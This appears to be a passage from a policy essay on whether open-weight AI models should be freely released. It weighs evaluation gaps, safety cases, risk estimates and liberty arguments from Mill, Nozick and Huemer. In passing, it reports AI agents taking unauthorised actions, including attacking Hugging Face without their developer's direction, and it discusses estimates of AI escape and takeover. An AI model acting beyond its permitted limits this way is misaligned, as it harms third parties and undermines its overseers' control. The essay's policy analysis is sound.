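A broader review for RAND reached a similarly bleak result. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing tests, mostly designed for closed models, miss risks particular to open ones, and proposes evaluation approaches that account for those risks. Of the 37 families of open models it reviewed, released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, only one met all four of the review's criteria, and most met none.

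A model can fail all four criteria and still be harmless. Many of the 37 families may be too weak to help with anything catastrophic, and a small developer may reasonably spend its money elsewhere. But the review undermines the argument that open models are safe because their developers have checked, since nobody has published the relevant checks for most of these models.

Governments have not supplied the missing evidence. NTIA, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, recommended that the federal government define which models should be tested before their weights become widely available, and that the results be public where possible. But MacCarthy (2026) points out in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the White House's voluntary tests apparently leave out open models.

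### A safety case for open release

In aviation and nuclear power, a company may have to present a safety case before it operates something dangerous. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Others can challenge any step of the argument.

AI companies have borrowed some of this approach. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve of them published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the companies' commitments using 65 criteria adapted from other high-risk industries. But these frameworks describe how a company intends to make decisions and don't have to show that a particular decision is right, as a safety case does.

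Özcan and colleagues propose something close to a safety case for open models. Developers would publish weights only when there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks, and the conditions would be stricter for more capable models. The Manhattan Institute's plan for regular American releases has a similar condition.

A developer has to show more to justify publishing a model's weights than to justify hosting the same model. The case for publishing can't rely on filters, monitoring or recall, and it has to hold for as long as copies exist. Suppose an attacker needs $1 million to make a model dangerous today, and few people who want to do so have that much. If the cost halves every year, it will be $125,000 in three years. By then, other people will also have built better tools to use with the model. A developer who argues that attackers are too poor or too unskilled therefore has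 to say how long that will remain true.

Defences can also improve over time, so a model that is risky to publish today might be safe to publish in five years, once hospitals have patched their systems and buildings have better air filters. A good safety case would list the defences it depends on and explain why they will be ready before attacks become easier.

OpenAI's study supplies part of the case that gpt-oss is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It gives much less support to unrestricted development, because it covers one carefully examined model and the policy wouldn't require anyone to make such a case. Supporters of that policy would need evidence that covers models their developers never test, including models that don't exist yet.

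### The premises of those who predict catastrophe

People who think that free access would probably end in catastrophe also owe an argument, and parts of theirs are no better measured.

| Premise | What people have measured | What the argument assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Models will be able to help with mass killing | Rapid gains on tests | That the gains carry over to a real laboratory or a defended power grid |
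| Many people will have those models | Open models trail closed ones by months | That the lag stays short for the most dangerous abilities |
| Someone will use them to kill on a huge scale | A few past groups that tried, such as Aum Shinrikyo | How many will try in future |
| Defences will be too slow | Slow repairs to open-source software | That protection against mass death will be just as slow |
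| AI systems will escape control | Unauthorised actions by agents in 2026 | That such behaviour will grow into a lasting loss of control |
| Restrictions would prevent this | Very little | That they would hinder attackers more than defenders |

Researchers have measured many of the relevant quantities in a short time, but they have not measured most of the numbers that determine *p*. Sotos's yearly probabilities and Greenblatt's 30 per cent for AI takeover may be sensible guesses, but nobody has tested them.

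Putting ranges into the formula shows how uncertain the result is. Someone who finds the evidence thin might allow for anything from one attempt every ten years to ten a year, a 0.1 to 10 per cent chance that an attempt would succeed without defences, and defences that miss 1 to 50 per cent of the attempts that would have worked. The yearly risk is then one in a million with the most hopeful value for every number and 39 per cent with the worst. The realistic range is narrower, because the numbers are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, but it is still far too wide to support a confident forecast in either direction.

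People who predict catastrophe can defend the claim that nobody has shown the risk to be low much more easily than the claim that the risk is high. A lack of tests supports the first claim but not the second, just as a lack of inspections doesn't show that a restaurant is dirty. Which claim a government needs before it can act depends on who bears the burden of proof.

The rule of three also makes pessimists hard to prove wrong, since a few more years without a catastrophe would hardly count against them. They should therefore say in advance which results would change their minds sooner. One could be a large trial in which beginners using the newest models did no better than beginners without them. Another could be a year in which well-monitored agents had many chances to break their limits and didn't. Pessimists who always answer that the next model will be different need to say which model's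 results they would accept.

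## Whether a right to freedom settles how much risk is allowed

People who can't agree on how likely a catastrophe is sometimes argue instead about whether adults have a right to run any AI model they like. But a right to do something doesn't make it harmless. Adults have a right to drink whisky, even though drinking kills many people, and to vote for a candidate who may start a war. Even if everyone has a right to download GPT-6 Astra, we would still need to predict what people would do with it to know whether free access is safe.

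Danger alone doesn't justify a ban either. Climbing Everest and driving to work are both dangerous, but few people want to ban them. Danger supports a ban only if other claims are also true, such as that the danger falls on people who never accepted it and that a ban would reduce it enough to be worth what people lose.

Both arguments therefore depend on how much risk one person may impose on another. Philosophers who care about liberty have tried to work this out and found it surprisingly hard.

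### Mill on danger to other people

The best-known account of when liberty may be limited comes from John Stuart Mill. In the first chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), he says that the only good reason for people to interfere with someone's liberty is to protect themselves. By this standard, someone who uses a model to write a bad novel, or who follows its advice and loses his own savings, should be left alone.

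Mill expects critics to object that nobody lives in isolation, since a ruined man's family and creditors suffer too. He answers by asking whether the man has broken a specific duty to someone. He says the law shouldn't punish people simply for being drunk, but should punish a soldier or policeman who is drunk on duty.

Mill writes that conduct leaves "the province of liberty" when it brings "a definite damage, or a definite risk of damage" to an individual or the public. Society can therefore act on a definite risk before the harm happens. But he thinks it should put up with "merely contingent" injury, such as the loss of useful work a drinker might have done sober.

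How this applies to AI depends on whether a "definite" risk is one we know exists or one whose size we know. The first reading covers publishing a model that can guide an amateur through making a contagious virus, but the second covers almost nothing about frontier AI. Mill's soldier suggests the first reading, because nobody can calculate the chance that one drunk sentry will let the enemy in.

Mill thinks that once conduct harms other people's interests, the question of whether interference would do more good than harm "becomes open to discussion", so harm alone doesn't show that society should ban the conduct. He also thinks that everyone owes a fair share of the work and sacrifice needed to defend society from injury. Given these views, a developer would have only a weak complaint about having to report dangerous incidents or pay for safety tests. But a government can't work out from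 Mill's principles how large the risk is or which rules would reduce it.

### Nozick on acts that might harm someone

Libertarians hold that nobody may violate another person's rights, but this rule is hard to apply to acts that only risk a violation. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick treats rights as a boundary around each person that others may not cross without consent. He admits that acts that might or might not cross it "pose serious problems for a natural-rights position".

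Under one possible rule, an act violates someone's rights when its expected harm to that person, the probability multiplied by the size of the harm, reaches a fixed value. But people who believe in natural rights think that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so the value can't be more than a penny. If we price a life at $10 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone has an expected harm of one penny, so driving past a pedestrian might violate her rights.

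Almost everything we do puts someone at some risk, so a right against all risk would forbid almost everything. Hayenhjelm and Wolff (2012) call this the "problem of paralysis" in their survey *The Moral Problem of Risk Impositions*.

Nozick also explains why compensating victims isn't always enough to make an act permissible. A man who hears that someone slipped, broke an arm and collected $2,000 might think that person lucky. But if a stranger told him, "I may break your arm next month, and I'll pay you $2,000 if I do", he would spend the month in fear. The victims of such attacks would be compensated, but people who were frightened and never attacked would not. The public therefore has a reason to prohibit such acts, even when the attacker can pay.

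Small risks are harder to deal with because acts that each carry too little risk to worry about can together pose a serious danger. Banning them all would be needlessly strict, since some could continue without raising the total risk to a worrying level, so somebody has to choose which to allow. Nozick points out that a railway may endanger a passer-by as much as a forced game of Russian roulette with enough empty chambers, but society allows the railway because it is valuable.

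He wonders whether an "invisible hand" could keep the total risk down without a central authority, but says nobody has described how it would work. Zuckerberg's balance of power is an attempt to describe one, and it works much better for software than for disease.

#### When nobody can pay

Nozick sees three ways for society to treat a risky act: forbid it, allow it if the person compensates anyone harmed, or allow it if the person compensates everyone exposed to the risk. Endörfer, who writes on the ethics of risk, expects compensation to be immensely important as a compromise for activities that are very beneficial but sometimes cause harm. Compensation suits most accidents with AI. If a company's AI agent deletes a customer's files, the company can pay for them.

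Compensation fails when the harm is mass death. At $10 million a life, someone who caused ten million deaths would owe $100 trillion, which is close to what the whole world produces in a year. No insurer could cover that, and the victims wouldn't be alive to collect it. Nozick suggests a partial solution, which is to let people sell in advance the right to any payment their estates would receive if someone killed them. But buyers would pay little for a claim against someone who could never pay it.

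Nozick is uneasy about forbidding risky acts to everyone who couldn't pay for the damage, because so many ordinary acts carry some risk. But he also asks, "Why should some have to bear the costs of others' freedom?" He answers that society may sometimes forbid the act but must then compensate the person it restricts. An epileptic who is forbidden to drive might never have hurt anyone, so the people who are safer without him on the road should make up for his disadvantage, perhaps by paying for taxis. But people owe no compensation to a man they stop from playing Russian roulette on them, or to a manufacturer who wants to use a dangerous process but has other ways to make money.

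A company barred from publishing its strongest model's weights resembles the manufacturer, since it can still sell hosted access. A rural clinic that loses the only security tool it can afford is more like the epileptic, so a government that restricts the tool should provide another. But replacements won't always work. For example, hosted access wouldn't compensate a dissident who needs to keep her plans off a company's servers.

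Libertarians disagree about whether Nozick's larger project succeeds. In *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, Warren (2026) argues that Nozick's attempt to reconcile even a minimal state with natural rights fails at every step. If Warren is right, it is harder to say who may decide which risks to allow, but people would still impose risks on one another.

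#### Later attempts to draw the line

Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, thinks a theory of rights can solve the problem, and proposes two principles meant to respect both the people who impose risks and the people exposed to them. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* is more pessimistic. It considers rescuing a right against risk by not counting risks below a threshold or by imposing a duty to compensate, and finds serious practical problems with both. It concludes that without a good account of where the threshold lies, the problem of paralysis seems fatal to such a right.

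Utilitarians can avoid paralysis by adding up everyone's gains and losses. But the encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* points out that this makes no moral distinction between accepting a serious danger for some advantage and exposing somebody else to the same danger for the same advantage. Most people think this difference matters a great deal.

### Living at someone else's mercy

Another tradition, which philosophers call republican, holds that people are free only if they don't depend on anyone else's goodwill. An enslaved man is unfree even if his master lets him do whatever he wants, because the master could change his mind. Republicans call this kind of dependence domination.

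Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, apply the idea to people who expose others to danger. In 2018, some residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tyres of self-driving cars that Google was testing there and threw rocks at them. One of the cars had nearly hit a couple's ten-year-old son. His mother complained that nobody had asked the family whether they wanted to take part in the test. Although the boy was unhurt, Maheshwari and Nyholm think the family suffered an injustice, because the people running the test had unchecked power to decide what risks the family lived with.

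AI companies can have this kind of power over their customers. A hospital that relies on a hosted model is at the provider's mercy if the provider can cut it off without explanation or appeal. But people are also at the mercy of a neighbour who can run an unmonitored system capable of starting a pandemic. Unrestricted access would reduce people's dependence on a few companies but make them rely more on the goodwill and competence of everyone with a dangerous model.

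*Freedom and Domination* (2024) discusses the objection, raised against the republican view, that freedom depends on how probable interference is, not on whether it is merely possible. My neighbour could stab me with a kitchen knife, but that hardly makes me unfree. Neither view supports leaving everyone unchecked. If the objection is right, we again need to forecast how likely the neighbour is to misuse the AI system. If mere possibility is enough to make me unfree, both the company and the neighbour need checks on their power, however well they behave.

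### A million users and a very small chance

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the forecast. Suppose a million people use an AI model, and each has a one-in-100-million chance per year of causing an event that kills ten million people. The expected number of deaths per user each year is

10,000,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 0.1

Almost no user would ever hurt anybody. Together, though, users would cause an expected 100,000 deaths a year, and the yearly chance of at least one such event would be about 1 per cent, according to the formula for many independent actors.

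Driving is a useful comparison because it is dangerous and nearly everyone accepts it. Figures in the philosopher Michael Huemer's *Is There a Right to Own a Gun?* (2003) imply that about 15 in every 100,000 Americans died in car accidents each year. If seven in ten Americans drove, that was roughly 0.0002 deaths per driver per year. The AI user in the example is therefore about 500 times as dangerous as a driver. Huemer's figures are more than twenty years old, but deaths per driver would have had to rise several hundredfold since then for a driver to be as dangerous as the AI user.

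The comparison changes completely with different inputs.

| Users | Yearly chance per user | Deaths per event | Expected deaths per user | Expected deaths in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 10 million | 0.1 | 100,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 50 billion | 10 million | 0.0002 | 200 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 trillion | 10 million | 0.00001 | 10 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1,000 | 0.00001 | 10 |
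| 100 million | 1 in 50 billion | 10 million | 0.0002 | 20,000 |

An AI user is about as dangerous as a driver in the second row, and about twenty times safer in the third and fourth. Users have the same right to freedom in every row, so we can't use that right to work out which row describes the real world.

If users had to compensate everyone for the risk, with each life valued at $10 million, each user would owe $1 million a year in the first row, $2,000 in the second and $100 in the third. Many people could pay $100, but almost nobody could pay $1 million.

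These averages may hide large differences between users. Ten people who each had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing the event would add as much risk as a million people at one in 100 million. If ten of a million users posed all the danger, banning the model would deny it to 999,990 harmless people. Nozick asks why the harmless epileptic should "bear the full burden of our inability" to tell in advance who will cause harm. Identifying the ten would be far better than a ban, but it would probably require some monitoring or identity checks, which unrestricted access rules out.

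Driving also differs from AI in who gains. Nozick discusses Charles Fried's suggestion that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks of death, since each gets to do the same in return. That is a good reason to accept ordinary driving. Nozick notes that this arrangement is less fair to children who die before they can benefit from it. It would also be unfair to people who died in an AI-assisted pandemic and had never had access to a useful model.

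### The comparison with guns

In his Open Forum article, David Wroe compares Zuckerberg's plan to giving all 8.3 billion people "very big guns" and hoping the good people outshoot the bad. He regards the American argument for arming law-abiding citizens as ideology, not an evidence-based way to reduce harm. Huemer makes a more careful case for gun ownership, and much of it could apply to AI.

Huemer argues that people have a *prima facie* right to own a gun, meaning a right that strong enough reasons can override. He accepts that nobody has a right to impose excessive risks, but thinks ordinary gun ownership doesn't impose them. Fatal gun accidents were rare, and over 89 per cent of adult murderers in America's 75 largest counties in 1988 already had criminal records. He adds that we don't normally prohibit something merely because it makes a crime easier, if the owner still has to decide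 to commit the crime.

Huemer's main argument concerns self-defence. He imagines a killer breaking into a house. The victim reaches for the gun beside his bed, but an accomplice grabs it and runs away, and the killer stabs the victim to death. Huemer thinks the accomplice's act is comparable to murder. A government that bans guns also knows that some people will die because they can't defend themselves. Since it would be wrong to murder one innocent person to prevent several killings, he concludes that a ban would be wrong even if it prevented several times as many killings as it contributed to. In *Gun Control, the Right to Self-Defense, and Reasonable Beneficence to All*, a response to Huemer, Crummett and Swenson call this one of the strongest arguments against gun control.

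#### Where the comparison works

A small clinic under attack by hackers is in much the same position as the victim in the bedroom. If its best defence is an open model and the government takes that away, the government shares some responsibility for the resulting harm. The comparison is much weaker for biological weapons, because owning a model doesn't protect anyone from infection the way a gun can stop a burglar.

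Huemer's point about separate decisions also doesn't cover every way AI can cause harm. A poisoner has to decide to misuse a model, but the agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone at OpenAI deciding that they should.

*Gun Rights and Noncompliance* (Huemer, 2016) answers the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who argues that guns are only one means to security and that a ban would respect people's rights if it left them much safer overall. Huemer replies that a ban wouldn't make everyone safer. For example, a woman whose violent husband outweighs her by fifty pounds may need a gun even if he doesn't have one. *Gun Rights as Deontic Constraints* (Huemer, 2019) defends this position again.

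Huemer's objection is good against a gun ban but less persuasive against AI restrictions meant to prevent pandemics. A restriction that prevented a pandemic would protect nearly everybody, including people who had wanted the restricted model. His objection still applies to restrictions meant to prevent cyberattacks, because some people could lose more protection than they gained.

Huemer also argues that law-abiding people would obey a gun ban while criminals ignored it. America had about 270 million guns, and even a hundred-year-old gun may still work, so criminals could still get guns after a ban. A ban on Kimi K3 would have the same problem because copies already exist, though a rule on publishing new frontier models would be easier to enforce.

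#### More destructive weapons

Huemer confines his argument to a ban on all private firearms. He thinks guns prevent about as many crimes as they cause, so he doesn't need to say exactly how much harm would override the right. He says the harm would have to be "many times greater" than the harm of a ban. When he asks whether someone may murder an innocent person to prevent a thousand other murders, he answers, "Perhaps". That leaves room to restrict weapons that could kill millions, but he doesn't say where the limit lies.

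Another defender of gun rights, writing in Public Discourse in 2018, does suggest limiting weapons to those proportionate to the threats their owners can reasonably expect. On this view, ordinary Americans don't need Patriot missiles to defend themselves, but Christians under constant threat from ISIS may be entitled to machine guns. The same standard would entitle people to better defensive AI as attackers' models improved, but not to every ability of a frontier model.

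*Toward a Universal Libertarian Theory of Weapon Control* describes a libertarian consensus on a different test, that people may own a weapon if they can confine its effects to aggressors. This test rules out owning a thermonuclear bomb. The article questions the consensus because a nuclear weapon might be the only defence against a meteor or an alien attack.

An AI model is hard to classify under this test because publishing its weights usually gives people the ability both to repair a browser and to make a contagious virus. Repairing a browser harms nobody, but someone who makes a contagious virus can't control whom it infects.

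### Combining a strong right with a forecast

We can include a strong right in the calculation instead of choosing between rights and numbers. Suppose unrestricted access would cause *D* expected deaths a year, and a restriction would prevent a share *e* of them. Let *C* be everything the restriction costs, including lost freedom, measured as an equivalent number of deaths. Someone who believes in a strong right might say that the deaths prevented must be at least *k* times the cost. The restriction then passes if

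*e* × *D* ≥ *k* × *C*

A utilitarian sets *k* at 1. Huemer's "many times" might mean 10 or more, though he gives no exact figure. The inputs below are also invented.

| Expected deaths without restriction (*D*) | Share prevented (*e*) | Cost of restriction (*C*) | Highest *k* at which it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 50% | 1,000 | 50 |
| 100,000 | 5% | 1,000 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 1,000 | 0.5 |

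If *k* is 10, only the first restriction passes. The second fails because it is too easy to evade, though the danger is just as great. The third does more harm than good, so even a utilitarian would reject it.

A theory of rights can help us choose *k* and affects how we value the freedom included in *C*, but we can't use it to work out how many people would die or how many a rule would save.

If the right to use AI were absolute, no number of deaths would justify restricting it. That would settle the policy without any forecast, but AI would be just as dangerous. Anyone who defends this view would also have to explain why the right to use AI outranks other people's right not to be killed. Huemer himself doubts that any right is absolute.

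### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof can decide whether a restriction passes this test. Suppose *e* is 50 per cent, *C* is 1,000 and *k* is 10, so a restriction passes if unrestricted access would cause at least 20,000 expected deaths a year. If the evidence is consistent with anything from 1,000 to 100,000, people who agree on the formula can still disagree about whether to restrict access.

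Under the precautionary principle, as Econlib describes it, governments should limit or prohibit an innovation until its inventors can show that it is harmless. Adam Thierer defends the opposite default in the Mercatus Center's *Permissionless Innovation*. He wants governments to allow innovation wherever possible and make the people who want precautionary rules explain why experiments should stop. Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025) quotes a later book in which he says that innovators should be free to proceed unless there is "a compelling reason" to rule out trial and error.

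Thierer's best examples come from transport. In Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation*, he says a strict precautionary principle would have banned planes, trains and cars at the start, when they were very risky. They became safer because people learned from failures. According to the article, his approach still leaves room for testing, certification and some regulation.

Early aircraft crashes killed the people on board and sometimes people on the ground, but others could learn from the crashes and build better planes. If the first serious error with a technology could kill ten million people, the harm would be too great to accept for the sake of learning from it. That would be a compelling reason not to rely on trial and error, so Thierer's own exception would apply.

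In 2026 Thierer complained that people treat AI systems as "hypothetical catastrophes just waiting to happen", according to The Week's *Meta: Zuckerberg's plea to liberate AI*. He is right that an AI catastrophe is still hypothetical, but so is any kind of disaster before it first happens.

Rosner and Bakir, in *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, object that some policymakers treat any precaution as hostility to technology. They describe the precautionary principle as acting on possible future harm before it is certain. That is much more reasonable than demanding proof of complete safety, which no developer could provide. Applied strictly, such a demand would also rule out restrictions, because no government can prove that they won't delay a vaccine or leave a few companies with too much power.

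The burden of proof can differ from case to case. A company that wants to publish a frontier model is in the best position to test it, and nobody can undo the release, so it is reasonable to make the company first provide evidence that the model is safe. A person who wants to run a modest model at home can't prove that she will never misuse it, so the government should have to justify any rule that restricts her.

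### What freedom requires of a restriction

Even a person who thinks the danger is large should accept some limits on how governments respond to it. A government that restricts a particular AI ability should have evidence, beyond a general fear of AI, that the ability adds to the danger and that the rule would reduce it.

The rule should also cover no more people or models than necessary. If only a few large models have the dangerous ability, a government has no reason to regulate a student who trains a small one. If checking orders for synthetic DNA would reduce the risk as much as restricting models, the government should check the orders, because that leaves more people free. Montana's right-to-compute law makes much of this a legal test by requiring restrictions to be necessary and narrow.

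Restrictions should expire unless the government can justify them again. A rule against publishing a model may make sense while hospitals are repairing their systems but not after they have finished. People and companies should also be able to appeal a decision to someone independent of the officials who made it. Otherwise, the government could gain the unchecked power that republican theorists fear in a master.

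Losing a freedom is a harm even when nobody dies because of it. Huemer makes a similar point about recreational shooting, which people often ignore because it looks trivial beside deaths, although it is a way of life for many gun owners. Some people care just as much about taking AI models apart and rebuilding them. Others use open-weight models in their work. The Cato Institute mentions that Ben Affleck used them with his own data for a recent film. Losing these freedoms wouldn't outweigh a likely pandemic, but a government should consider the loss when deciding whether a small reduction in risk justifies a ban.
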